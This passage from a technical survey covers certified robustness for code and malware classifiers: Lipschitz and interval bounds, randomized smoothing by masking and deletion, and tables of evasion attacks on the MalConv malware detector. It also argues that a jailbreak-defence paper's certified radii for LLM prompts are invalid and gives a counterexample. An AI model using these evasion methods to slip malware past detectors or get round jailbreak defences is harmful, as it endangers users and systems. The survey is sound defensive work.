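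The same language could describe inserting dead code. The pattern would match any semicolon outside a `for` header, and the function would return a semicolon followed by `int unused = 0;`. The language is poorly suited to consistent renaming because it replaces each matched piece independently. To give all 12 occurrences of a variable the same new name, a specification would have to treat the entire program as one piece, which gives up the advantage of describing edits locally.

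Zhang and colleagues use such specifications for training in a method called A3T. Searching for harmful edits gives a lower bound on the worst loss an attacker can cause, while bounding a box gives an upper bound, because the box also contains texts that no edit produces. A3T splits the specified edits between these two techniques. It searches over the edits that boxes handle poorly, such as deletions, keeps the most harmful results, and draws a box around each to cover the remaining edits, such as synonyms. The training loss is the highest value found.

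That value may lie above or below the true worst case, so A3T does not produce a certificate. The researchers instead measure the trained models' exhaustive accuracy, the share of texts that a model classifies correctly in every version the specification allows. They compute it by enumerating those versions, which is feasible because their test specifications are small. In 2021 the same three researchers certified LSTMs, networks that read a text one token at a time and update an internal state after each token. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say that procedure can handle a small number of edits.

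Work on PDF malware comes closest to covering edits to a syntax tree. A PDF file is a tree of nested objects, much like the syntax tree a compiler builds from a program. Yizheng Chen and co-authors used convex bounds, a family that includes intervals and linear bounds, to certify PDF malware classifiers against inserting and deleting whole subtrees. One such edit can add any amount of content, so it can be far larger than a one-token change.

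A box can cover such an edit if the classifier's input is a fixed list of yes-or-no features recording which paths occur in the tree. Inserting a subtree then only switches some features from 0 to 1, so an interval of [0, 1] for each of those features covers every possible insertion at that place. Most code models instead read tokens in order, so an inserted statement moves all the tokens after it. We could give a code model path features, but they don't record the order of statements, and reordering two statements can introduce a bug.

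### A Lipschitz constant for edit distance

LipsLev, a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, handles insertions and deletions by bounding how much a single edit can change the classifier's scores, without drawing a box around the edited inputs. The edit-distance certificates of Huang and colleagues in *RS-Del* also cover insertions and deletions, but they rely on sampling, whereas LipsLev's hold with certainty.

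Let g(S) be the margin at text S, meaning the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival. Suppose we know a number G such that

|g(S) − g(S′)| ≤ G · d(S, S′) for all texts S′,

where d is the edit distance. G is a Lipschitz constant for the margin. Each edit lowers the margin by at most G, so the certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down, for whichever rival gives the smallest result. With a margin of 2.7 and G = 1, two edits can't change the answer. Computing the margin takes one run of the network, and the same run gives the radius whatever its size.

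The work lies in finding G. The researchers compute a constant for each layer and multiply them, but edit distance counts changed characters, and the layers inside a network pass on sequences of vectors. They therefore switch to ERP distance, a version of edit distance for such sequences. Inserting or deleting a vector costs its length, and replacing one vector with another costs the distance between them. For a convolutional network with l layers, the result is

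G = ‖w_y − w_ŷ‖ · M(K₁) · … · M(K_l) · M(E).

M(E) is the most that one character edit can change the embedded sequence. It equals the largest norm of any embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is larger. For a convolutional layer, M(K) is the sum of the norms of the matrices in its window, since one changed input affects every output whose window includes it. The first factor is the difference between the final weights for the two classes.

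This argument still holds for insertions because a convolution applies the same weights at every position. Inserting a character near the front shifts the later outputs by one position but doesn't change their values. The network then sums the outputs over all positions, and the sum doesn't depend on their order.

An ordinary network has too large a constant for this to be useful. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, a conventionally trained model had G = 129 and reached 87.2% accuracy but zero certified accuracy. The researchers therefore divide each layer's output by its constant, during and after training, so that G is at most 1. On the same validation data, this gave 66.6% accuracy and 7.2% certified accuracy at distance 1. They also added a penalty on G to the training loss. With the strongest penalty, one model reached 56.2% accuracy and 55.7% certified accuracy, but always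 giving the same answer also scores 55.7% on SST-2.

The table compares LipsLev with the other methods on all four datasets. For each dataset, it shows whichever of three models has the highest accuracy certified by LipsLev at distance 1. The three models differ in how they measure vector length. The last column gives the accuracy remaining after the Charmer attack, which is an upper limit on the accuracy any method can certify at distance 2. All figures are percentages.

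| Dataset | Accuracy | Exhaustive check, distance 1 | Intervals, distance 1 | LipsLev, distance 1 | LipsLev, distance 2 | Under attack, distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.80 | 62.07 | 29.10 | 38.80 | 13.93 | 46.47 |
| SST-2 | 69.69 | 45.22 | 19.00 | 18.69 | 1.83 | 26.11 |
| Fake-News | 98.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 91.33 | 75.33 | 79.33 |
| IMDB | 74.57 | 67.43 | 61.50 | 31.37 | 5.90 | 59.77 |

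On AG-News, LipsLev certifies 38.80% of items at distance 1, although the exhaustive check shows that 62.07% are robust. At distance 2 it certifies 13.93%, and the true figure could be anywhere between that and 46.47%. The bounds are nearly tight on Fake-News, but that result comes from only 50 articles. On IMDB, the interval method certifies almost twice as many reviews as LipsLev at distance 1, but it is not a practical alternative. In this experiment it has to run the first layers on every altered text, so it takes at least as long as the exhaustive check and gives a weaker result.

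LipsLev's advantage is speed. It took about 0.01 seconds or less per text for all but a few of the models, and under 0.02 seconds for the slowest. The paper reports a speedup of four to seven orders of magnitude over the other methods. The times in its main table give a somewhat smaller speedup, with LipsLev about 900 to 138,000 times faster than the exhaustive check.

Longer texts were easier to certify. The AG-News items with a certificate at distance 1 averaged 259 characters, compared with 228 for those without one. The researchers attribute this to a single character mattering less to the meaning of a long text. Programs are often longer than news items, so they should benefit, but a radius of two characters covers very few of the edits programmers make. Even renaming `i` to `j` in the header `for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)` takes three edits, because the loop counter appears three times.

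The method also doesn't apply to the networks that most code models use. Every model in the experiments had a single convolutional layer. The theorem allows more layers, but their Lipschitz constants multiply. Abad Rocamora and colleagues name three obstacles to extending the method to transformers, the family that includes CodeBERT and current large language models. Transformers usually read tokens made of several characters, and changing one character can change how the text is split into tokens. Without such tokens, transformers do poorly on character-level tasks. Attention, their central operation, has no Lipschitz constant.

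### What attention and softmax do to the bounds

An attention layer combines information from different tokens. It computes three vectors for each token, called the query, the key and the value. The dot product of one token's query with another's key gives a score for how much the second token should contribute to the first token's output. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and each token's output is the weighted average of the values.

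Both the query and the key depend on the input, so the attention scores contain products of two uncertain numbers. If the embeddings double, the scores grow fourfold, and no single constant can limit the effect of a change on all inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) collects the bounds that hold within a limited region. One of them multiplies the square of the input's size by n(n + 1), where n is the number of tokens. The bound for a 1,000-token program is therefore about 99 times the bound for a 100-token program, before counting the growth in the input's size. A later bound is tighter by a factor of roughly √n. Replacing the dot product with a distance between query and key gives attention a constant that doesn't depend on the input's size, but the constant still grows with the length of the sequence. A developer would also have to build the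 model that way from the start.

Linear bounds don't need a global constant, but products loosen them as well. Suppose a query entry q and a key entry k both lie between 0 and 1. Then q and k are both linear upper bounds on the product qk. At q = 1 and k = 0 the product is 0, so the bound q is too high by 1 while the bound k is exact. At q = 0 and k = 1 the reverse is true. The smaller of the two bounds is never too high by more than 0.25, but it isn't linear. If a verifier kept both bounds for every product, the number of combinations would double with each one, and a layer of width 768 forms 7.68 million such products for an input of 100 tokens.

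Shi and co-authors (2020) always used the first of the two bounds. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) use both in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. The smaller of two numbers a and b equals a − ReLU(a − b), so they write the combined bound with a ReLU and apply existing methods for bounding ReLUs. One version of their tool chooses between the two bounds by a fixed rule. The other tries many mixtures of the two and stops when one proves the property. Liu and co-authors report tighter results than Shi's method on most of 1,400 verification tasks, though verification takes longer.

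Softmax causes a loss of precision similar to that of the repeated variable. If two tokens have scores that can each lie anywhere in [−1, 1], either softmax weight can range from 0.12 to 0.88. When both tokens have the value 10, their weighted average is always 10, because the weights add up to 1. Interval arithmetic treats the weights as independent, so it gives roughly [2.4, 17.6].

*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) removes much of this slack by optimizing the softmax exactly instead of relaxing it. On one set of small attention blocks with 16 dimensions, it certified 62.5% of cases, compared with 50.0% for a branch-and-bound verifier limited to 600 seconds. On another set with 32 dimensions, it certified 50.0%, compared with 29.2%. It took less than a tenth of a second per case, while the branch-and-bound verifier took several minutes.

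Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, argues that softmax is not the main difficulty. He studies how hard it is to find the exact worst case for a single attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer. A fast algorithm exists when the query is fixed and the other tokens vary within boxes, but if the query varies too, the problem is NP-hard with as few as two tokens. This is compatible with the results of *Vertex-Softmax*, since a better treatment of softmax can still tighten loose bounds, but it suggests that improving that treatment alone will eventually stop helping.

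One of Ataei's results looks promising for code. If each token comes from a finite list of substitutes, such as a set of permitted names, instead of varying within a box, the exact worst case of one attention head can be computed efficiently even when the query varies. However, the result treats tokens as independent, so it has the same problem with repeated variables. It also helps mainly in the first layer. That layer mixes information from all the tokens, so later layers receive vectors that can take a vast number of values, and a verifier has to go back to bounding a region.

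Attention also spreads uncertainty across positions. Renaming `buf` changes 12 of the function's 100 tokens, but after one attention layer the values are uncertain at every position that attends to any of the 12. In a convolutional network with a window of five, each changed token affects only five outputs per layer.

### The largest verified transformers, and source code

Liu and colleagues tested ten models trained to recognize the sentiment of a text, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT. TinyBERT is probably the largest complete transformer in the recent verification work described here. Ataei studied a larger model, GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, and computed bounds for every head. These bounds were tighter than CROWN's on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty. But Ataei verified each head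 separately, for small changes to its input vectors, so the bounds don't show what the whole network would output. CodeBERT and the other pre-trained code models in the attack experiments are full-sized networks, and the models behind current coding agents are far larger.

Apart from size, these results also differ from a certificate for code in the changes they cover. Liu and colleagues look for the largest ball they can certify around the embedding of each selected word. The certificate covers a replacement only if its embedding lies inside the ball, and a ball small enough to verify may contain no other token. The certificate would then be valid but cover no edit that anyone could type. Ataei's main theorem is less useful for code for the same reason. It shows that the error of his bound shrinks with the square of the perturbation, which helps for images because they can change by arbitrarily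 small amounts, but replacing `buf` with even the nearest other name moves the embedding a fixed distance.

Nobody appears to have published a deterministic certificate for a transformer that reads source code, though one could have appeared in a study on something else. Producing one for identifier distance 1 and a fixed list of names would not be difficult. The exhaustive check at the start of this section needs 70,000 runs of the model, fewer than the 100,000 samples that Cohen and colleagues drew for each image, and its result holds with certainty. The certificate would not cover names outside the list. For two renamed identifiers, the same check needs 2.1 billion runs, and no existing bound for transformers is known to be tight enough to replace them.

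## Theorems on randomized smoothing: the largest radius discrete noise can certify

Randomized smoothing works with transformers of any size because its proofs use only the base classifier's votes, not the network's internal structure. The certified radius depends on those votes and the kind of noise, and the noise that suits programs limits the radius much more tightly than the noise used for images.

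### The Gaussian radius

Cohen and colleagues add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Let p_A be the share of noisy copies that the base classifier puts in the most common class, and p_B the share of the runner-up. They prove that the vote cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 because 99% of a standard normal variable's values lie below 2.33. With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If p_A is 0.99 and σ is 0.5, the radius is about 1.16.

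The proof bounds how many A votes an attacker can remove by shifting the image by δ. It uses only p_A, the share of noisy copies of the original image that the base classifier labels A. Many classifiers have that share, so the proof considers the one that loses the most A votes when the centre of the noise moves. This worst classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and assigns A only on the side away from the shift. Its share of A votes after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Since the real classifier could be this one, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

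The radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. Gaussian noise can turn any image into any other, though with a tiny probability, so a classifier that outputs A on every noisy copy of one image must output A almost everywhere.

None of this works directly on tokens, which, like bytes, have no values in between. Adding noise to a token's vocabulary number and rounding the result doesn't help, because adjacent numbers can belong to unrelated tokens, such as `buf` and `while`.

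We could add the noise to the embeddings instead. Suppose replacing `buf` with another name moves its embedding by a distance D. Renaming all 12 occurrences then moves the whole input by √12 · D, or about 3.5D. To cover that distance with a vote share of 0.99, σ has to be about 1.5D. With that much noise, even an ideal observer who sees one noisy embedding could tell the two names apart only 63% of the time. The certificate also wouldn't cover insertions.

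### Hiding an edit in the noise

The principle behind the Gaussian proof applies to any random alteration, and *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston et al., 2020) states it in that general form. Randomly altering an input gives a probability distribution over altered copies. If the distributions for x and x′ are close enough, the same answer wins the vote for both. The larger the winning margin at x, the further apart the distributions may be. The paper applies this to training data with altered labels, but its definition also covers programs.

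For programs, the simplest measure of closeness is how often the two inputs can produce the same altered copy. Suppose we can generate copies of x and x′ in pairs, so that each copy follows the noise distribution for its own input and the two are identical with probability 1 − β. The base classifier gives identical copies the same answer, so each class's vote share differs by at most β between x and x′. A class with share p_A at x therefore still wins at x′ if p_A − β > 1/2.

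β is 1 when the noise leaves programs unchanged, because different programs then always give different copies. Deleting everything reduces β to 0, but the classifier then receives only an empty file. Useful noise has to remove most traces of a small edit while leaving enough of the program to classify.

### Masking

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) keeps k randomly chosen pixels of an image and replaces the rest with a symbol that means "no information". The same method works on the h positions of a token sequence.

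Suppose x and x′ differ at r positions. We choose one random set of k positions and keep the same set in both programs. If the set avoids all r differences, the two masked copies are identical. There are C(h, k) ways to choose k positions out of h, and C(h − r, k) of them avoid the differences, so the copies can differ only with probability

β = 1 − C(h − r, k) / C(h, k).

A class's vote share at x comes from two groups of sets: those that avoid the differences and those that include at least one. The first group contributes the same votes at x′. The second contributes between 0 and β for each program, so the share can change by at most β. Since β grows with r, the bound for r changes also covers any smaller number.

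If we keep 10 of the 100-token function's positions, β is 0.10 for one changed token, so a class with more than 60% of the vote at x is safe against any single substitution. β rises to 0.48 for six changes and 0.53 for seven. Even a unanimous vote can't be certified against seven changes, because the guaranteed share falls to 0.47, below one half.

With more than two classes, the winner can have less than half the vote. Levine and Feizi therefore give a second condition, p_A − β > p_B + β, which compares the winner with the runner-up. If the winner has 50% and the runner-up 10%, this condition allows any β below 0.2, while the simpler condition certifies nothing. But the second condition requires estimating the shares of all the classes at once, which makes each estimate less precise.

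Levine and Feizi's results on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits show how the choice of k affects accuracy. With 45 pixels kept, the voting model classified about 97% of the images correctly, and the median certified radius was 8 pixels. The formula allows a radius of at most 11 in that case. With five pixels kept, it allows up to 101, but accuracy fell to about 32%.

Masking covers only substitutions, because an insertion shifts all the later tokens.

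### Deletion and the longest common subsequence

In RS-Del, Huang and colleagues delete each token with probability p, independently of the others, and close the gaps. The base classifier sees the surviving tokens in their original order. Let μ be the winning class's vote share at x. At every program within edit distance r, that class has a share of at least

μ − 1 + p^r.

Random deletions alone can protect against insertions and substitutions as well, because two similar programs have most of their tokens in common, and deletion often reduces both to pieces of this shared sequence.

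The proof uses the longest common subsequence z of the programs x and x′, which is the longest sequence that we can obtain from both by deleting tokens. For `while ( i < n )` and `while ( i <= n )`, z is `while ( i n )`. Let m be the number of tokens of x outside z, and m′ the number of tokens of x′ outside z. Both are 1 in this example.

The noise deletes all m tokens of x outside z with probability p^m. When it does, it leaves a random subsequence of z in which each token has survived with probability 1 − p. Similarly, the noise deletes all m′ tokens of x′ outside z with probability p^m′, leaving a random subsequence with the same distribution. Let a be the probability that the base classifier gives the winning answer on such a subsequence.

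The share μ at x consists of p^m · a plus the votes from copies in which some token outside z survived. These other copies have a total probability of 1 − p^m, so they contribute at most that much. It follows that

p^m · a ≥ μ − 1 + p^m.

At x′ we count only the votes from pieces of z and treat all the others as lost. The winning class then has a share of at least

p^m′ · a ≥ p^(m′ − m) · (μ − 1 + p^m).

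The last step is to find the worst combination of r edits. Suppose the attacker makes s substitutions, i insertions and d deletions. Then m is at most s + d, because only substituted and deleted tokens of x can drop out of the common sequence. The change in length, m′ − m, is i − d. This gives a lower bound of p^(i − d) · (μ − 1 + p^(s + d)).

If all r edits are substitutions, the bound is μ − 1 + p^r. If all are insertions, it is p^r · μ, which is higher by (1 − μ)(1 − p^r). If all are deletions, it is (μ − 1 + p^r)/p^r, which is higher than the substitution bound when that bound is positive. Replacing any single insertion or deletion with a substitution also lowers a positive bound, so mixed attacks are no worse than substitutions alone, which proves the theorem.

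For the two `while` conditions, a deletion rate of 0.9 and a vote share of 0.95 guarantee a share of at least 0.85 after the edit. With two classes, the certificate holds for every r with μ − 1 + p^r > 1/2. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to more classes by proving that any other class's share can rise by at most 1 − p^r within distance r. The prediction therefore cannot change within that distance if the top class leads the runner-up by more than 2(1 − p^r).

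### The tight bound, and why edit distance resists it

The Gaussian certificate is tight because its proof identifies the worst possible base classifier. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) does the same for substitution noise. This noise keeps each token with probability q and otherwise replaces it with one of the K other tokens in the vocabulary, chosen uniformly at random.

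Each noisy copy has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the noise produces it from x divided by the probability that the noise produces it from x′. To build the worst classifier, we answer A on the copies with the highest ratios first, because they add the most to the share at x relative to what they add at x′. We stop when the share at x reaches p_A. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on the best way to test one hypothesis against another, implies that no classifier with the same share at x has a lower share at x′.

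Only the r positions where x and x′ differ affect the ratio, so we don't have to list every copy, which would be infeasible because a vocabulary of 1,000 gives 10^300 sequences of 100 tokens. If a copy agrees with x at a of these positions and with x′ at b of them, its ratio is (qK/(1 − q))^(a − b). The exponent ranges from −r to r, so there are only 2r + 1 possible ratios, and simple counting gives the probability of each. Lee and colleagues also show by symmetry that the result depends only on r, not on which tokens changed. They can therefore compute the vote share needed for each radius once and look it up for every input.

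With 1,000 tokens in the vocabulary and q = 0.1, certifying against one substitution with substitution noise requires a vote share above 0.599. Masking that keeps 10 of 100 positions requires 0.6, so the tight bound gains almost nothing. For seven substitutions, masking cannot certify at any vote share, but substitution noise can if the share exceeds 0.9968. This is because random replacement occasionally produces the token an attacker would choose, so a nearly unanimous vote is weak evidence that the token is harmless.

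For edit distance, the likelihood ratios are much harder to group. Under random deletion, the probability of a copy depends on how many ways it can be obtained, so two attacks that each make a single edit can give the same copy different ratios. For example, the copy `i + 1` can arise from `i = i + 1` in two ways, using either occurrence of `i`. If an attacker changes the first `i` to `j`, only one way is left and the ratio is 2. If the attacker changes `=` to `<` instead, there are still two ways and the ratio is 1.

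A tight certificate would therefore have to count subsequences separately for each edited program, and the number of edited programs grows exponentially with r. Huang and colleagues considered this infeasible, though they did not prove that a tight bound is impossible to compute, and chose a looser bound that depends only on the number of edits. They note that a tight bound exists for unordered sets of points, where the edit distance depends only on the sizes of the sets and their overlap.

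### The ceilings

Suppose the base classifier gives the right answer on every altered copy of x. The vote share is then 1, and any remaining limit on the radius comes from the noise and the proof.

For masking, the condition becomes β < 1/2. If masking keeps only one position, β = r/h, so it can certify fewer than h/2 changes. For the 100-token function, the limit is 49 changed tokens, but a classifier given one token at a time can hardly recognize a bug. If masking keeps half the tokens or more, it cannot certify even one change.

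The formula also applies if each position stands for a whole identifier, and Han and colleagues use a variant of it in their certificate for renaming. With seven identifiers, the basic bound covers at most three renamings when smoothing keeps one identifier, one when it keeps two or three, and none when it keeps four.

For deletion, p^r has to be at least 1/2, so the radius is at most

log(1/2) / log p.

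The table shows how much of the 100-token function the classifier can see if a perfect vote is to certify a given radius.

| Radius, in tokens | Lowest deletion rate | Tokens left by deletion, on average | Most tokens masking can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50 | 49 |
| 5 | 87.1% | 13 | 12 |
| 12 | 94.4% | 6 | 5 |
| 49 | 98.6% | 1.4 | 1 |

Roughly the same limit applies to both methods. They can certify a change of r tokens only if, on average, fewer than about 0.7 of the changed tokens survive the noise. Otherwise, most noisy copies contain some part of the edit.

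Covering a rename of `buf` at all its occurrences requires a radius of 12. The classifier would then have to find the defect from about six scattered tokens. Suppose a buffer overflow is visible only when three particular tokens survive together, such as the two lengths that should match and the comparison between them. At a deletion rate of 94.4%, this happens in about one copy in 5,700, and even at 50% in only one in eight. The classifier can still reach the right answer on the other copies from general features of the code, but the overflow isn't visible in them.

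Executable files have an advantage because the ceiling depends on the deletion rate, not the length of the input. A rate of 99.5% allows a radius of up to 138 bytes. It leaves an average of 5,000 bytes of a one-megabyte file, but only half a token of the 100-token function. RS-Del measured a median radius of 137 bytes at this rate, just below the ceiling.

The ceilings are also a quick check on published results. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies masking to the prompts of a language model. It reports a median certified radius of 8 tokens with 70% of the tokens kept, and 28 tokens with 10% kept. The correct ceilings are 0 and 6, so the reported radii are not valid certificates. The discrepancy comes from the paper's theorem, which requires a lead of more than 1 − 2(1 − β) over the runner-up, while the proof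 gives 2β, which is larger by 1. A counterexample is a classifier that answers "harmful" unless it sees one particular token. On a prompt without that token, its vote is unanimous. If an attacker puts the token in one position and 70% of the tokens are kept, 70% of the masked copies contain it and the vote changes.

Lowering the share of votes a class needs to win raises the largest radius that can be certified for it. Huang and colleagues let the user set this threshold. At a deletion rate of 87.1%, majority voting can certify up to five edits. If 10% of the votes are enough to flag a function as defective, a unanimous "defective" vote can certify up to 16. A "safe" verdict then needs 90% of the votes, and even a unanimous one certifies no edits. The lower threshold suits malware detection, where attackers mostly want to hide malicious files, but it also makes false alarms more likely.

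### The cost of sampling

The 100-token function has 2^100 possible deletion patterns, about 10^30, so the certifier has to estimate the vote from a sample. In RS-Del, Huang and colleagues use one batch of random copies to find the winning class and a fresh batch to calculate a lower bound on its share of the vote. If they used the same batch for both, a class that won by luck would also get an inflated estimate.

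Even a unanimous sample does not prove a share of 1. If the true share were 0.933, a sample of 100 copies would be unanimous with probability 0.933^100, or about 0.001. With the error probability α set to 0.001, the certified lower bound on the share is therefore only 0.933. In general, n unanimous votes give a lower bound of α^(1/n), which is 0.993 for 1,000 votes.

The next table gives the largest radius that a unanimous sample can certify. The Gaussian radius is a Euclidean length for σ = 1, and the deletion radii are numbers of edits.

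| Unanimous votes | Proved share | Gaussian radius | Radius at 95% deletion | Radius at 99.5% deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50 | 11 | 113 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 2.46 | 13 | 135 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 3.20 | 13 | 138 |
| Exact vote | 1 | no limit | 13 | 138 |

With Gaussian noise, a larger sample always allows a larger radius, although the gains shrink. With deletion noise, 1,000 samples bring the radius close to its maximum, and more samples add little. Substitution noise is more like Gaussian noise in this respect. Certifying seven substitutions requires a share of 0.9968, which cannot be established with 1,000 samples but can be with 10,000.

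Real votes are seldom unanimous. If 950 of 1,000 copies get the winning answer, the proved share is about 0.92, and the radius at 95% deletion falls from 13 to 10. Ordinary classifiers generally do poorly on programs with random deletions, so Huang and colleagues train the base classifier on such programs to get a high share.

Masking sometimes makes sampling unnecessary. Keeping two of 100 tokens gives only 4,950 possible masked copies, and keeping three of seven identifiers gives only 35, so the certifier can run the base classifier on every copy. The vote is then exact, and the certificate holds with certainty.

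### Which limits a better proof could remove

A voting model can be robust to more changes than the ceilings allow a certifier to prove. For example, a base classifier that ignores its input never changes its answer, so its true radius is infinite, yet masking certifies fewer than h/2 changes for it. The certifier can't rule out that an unseen token would change the classifier's answer.

A better analysis of the same vote cannot rule this out. Suppose the base classifier outputs "safe" if it sees the name `zq7` and "defective" otherwise. On a function that doesn't contain `zq7`, it outputs "defective" for every masked or shortened copy. If an attacker renames all 12 occurrences of `buf` to `zq7`, the share of "defective" votes under random deletion falls to exactly p^12, the value RS-Del's bound guarantees. A tight Neyman–Pearson bound would therefore not increase the largest certifiable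 radius for renaming to an unused name. It could help only against other edits, such as changing only some occurrences of a repeated token.

A certifier needs information beyond the vote share to exceed the ceiling. Some methods for images, described in a survey by Li and colleagues, also estimate how fast the vote changes as the image changes. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) computes the certificate by querying the base classifier under several noise distributions, but still uses only one for the vote. Neither approach carries over easily to masked programs, because tokens don't change gradually and trying several masking rates on the same function would never show how the classifier reacts to `zq7`. Lee and colleagues obtain larger radii by assuming that the base classifier is a decision tree, whose structure they can analyse. Using a transformer's structure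 would bring back the problems of deterministic verification.

Other limits apply to the voting model itself, whatever the proof. The more noise the model uses, the less of the program it sees, and its accuracy on unaltered programs usually falls. The noise also forces the model to treat similar programs similarly. At a deletion rate of 94.4%, the votes on two functions that differ by one substituted token can differ by at most 5.6 percentage points. If one function is defective and the other is its repaired version, a model that classifies both correctly must give the right answer at most 52.8% of the vote on at least one of them. Distinguishing such a vote from a tie at α = 0.001 would take around 3,000 samples, and with fewer the model would usually abstain.

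## Sampled certificates measured on text and executable files

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del, the random-deletion method, on malware detection. Their base classifier, MalConv, is a convolutional network that reads an executable's raw bytes in separate 500-byte windows and ignores everything after the first two megabytes. They trained it on files with randomly deleted bytes, then classified each test file by a vote over the model's predictions on 1,000 shortened copies. They used another 4,000 copies to compute the certified radius, with an error probability α of 0.05.

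Most of the experiments used Sleipnir2, which has 13,904 test files. Its malicious files come from a public malware repository and its benign ones from a Windows 7 machine with more than 300 software packages. The second dataset, VTFeed, has 27,832 test files from two weeks of submissions in 2020 to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus products. A file counts as malicious if at least 40 of 68 products flagged it and as benign if none did. VTFeed excludes files flagged by 1 to 39 products, so its files are probably easier to classify than those a detector would have to classify in practice.

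### Radii close to the ceiling

The table gives the Sleipnir2 results for certificates that cover any mix of byte insertions, deletions and substitutions. The ceiling is the radius a perfect vote would produce at each deletion rate. The last column gives the median, across files, of the radius as a percentage of file size.

| Deletion rate | Accuracy | Median radius, bytes | Ceiling, bytes | Median share of file |
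|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.9% | no certificate | no certificate | no certificate |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 | 0.0023% |
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 | 0.0052% |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 | 0.0093% |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 | 0.0262% |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 | 0.0555% |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 | 0.2269% |

Up to a deletion rate of 99%, the median file gets the largest radius the method can give. At 99.5%, it falls one byte short because of sampling, since even 4,000 unanimous votes prove a radius of only 137. They would prove the same radius at the stricter α of 0.001 that Cohen and colleagues used for images. A better detector could therefore hardly raise these medians. It could help only by staying accurate at higher deletion rates, where MalConv starts to fail.

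On VTFeed, the median radii at 97% and 99% deletion are again 22 and 68 bytes, but accuracy falls from 98.9% without smoothing to 92.1% and 86.9%. The deletion rate determines the median radius on both datasets, but the loss of accuracy depends on the files.

Overall accuracy also understates how much smoothing weakens malware detection. The researchers tuned every detector to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of benign files. At that setting, MalConv misses 1.8% of the malicious files in Sleipnir2 without smoothing and 6.8% with 99.5% deletion, nearly four times as many. Certified accuracy at a radius of 128 bytes is about 91%.

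Huang and colleagues then lowered the share of votes needed to call a file malicious. At 99.5% deletion and a threshold of 5%, the median radius rises to 578 bytes for malicious files and drops to 10 for benign files, with about the same error rates as before. A threshold of 0.5% raises the ceiling for malicious files to 1,057 bytes, but the median falls back to 506. The 506-byte radius corresponds to a proved vote share of about 93%, so the detector's inconsistent votes are the limit here.

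Certifying all of Sleipnir2's test files at 95% deletion took 65 hours of computing, or about 17 seconds per file. Running ordinary MalConv on the same files took five minutes. On VTFeed, certification took 500 hours and ordinary MalConv took four minutes. The researchers had not optimized their code, but even optimized code would have to run the model thousands of times per file.

### How much 137 bytes covers

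A radius of 137 bytes is 0.0555% of the file, which implies a typical file size of about 247,000 bytes. Such a radius still covers a huge number of possible files. The researchers count more than 10^606 within a radius of 128 around a 10 KB file.

For a practical comparison, Huang and colleagues looked at YARA, which many companies use to find malware by matching files against hand-written rules. They ran a commercial rule set on a sample of VTFeed files, and in 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes of the file triggered the rule. An attacker could therefore prevent any one of these matches with an edit smaller than the ones RS-Del can certify against. One file may match several rules, so the figure doesn't mean 83% of the files could escape detection altogether.

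Published attacks on neural detectors are often much larger. The researchers ran five of them, one in two versions, against ordinary MalConv and against RS-Del at 97% deletion. A white-box attacker can inspect the model and compute gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its output. The success rate is the share of detected malicious files that escaped in at least one of five attempts.

| Attack | Median edit distance | Success on MalConv, Sleipnir2 / VTFeed | Success on RS-Del, Sleipnir2 / VTFeed |
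|---|---|---|---|
| HField: edits header fields | 17 bytes | 0.6% / 1.0% | 0% / 0% |
| HDOS: edits an obsolete header | 58 bytes | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Disp, black-box: moves code to a new section | 17.2 KB | 0.8% / 10.9% | 0% / 0% |
| Disp, white-box | 17.2 KB | 73.8% / 94.1% | 56.7% / 74.5% |
| Slack: fills unused regions | 34.7 KB | 57.9% / 96.0% | 85.3% / 43.9% |
| GAMMA: appends parts of benign files | 2.10 MB | 99.2% / 76.2% | 54.1% / 100% |

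Four of the six attacks change at least 17 KB, more than 100 times the median radius at 99.5% deletion. The two header attacks are small enough for a certificate to cover, but they hardly ever fooled the undefended detector. At the 97% deletion used in this test, a certificate can cover at most 22 bytes, so only HField's typical edit falls within that limit. A certificate also rules out small attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it doesn't protect against the published attacks that work best.

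Smoothing has mixed results against attacks outside the certified radius. It made the Slack attack more successful on Sleipnir2 and the GAMMA attack more successful on VTFeed. The researchers suspect that these attacks add so much material that they obscure the malicious signal. Random deletion would not undo that. If GAMMA appends 2.1 MB to a 247 KB file, roughly nine in ten of the bytes left in each shortened copy come from the appended part.

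When files were built to fool ordinary MalConv and then tested on RS-Del, the white-box attacks Disp and Slack succeeded less than 3% of the time, but GAMMA succeeded on at least 99.6% of files.

### Why an executable survives 99.5% deletion

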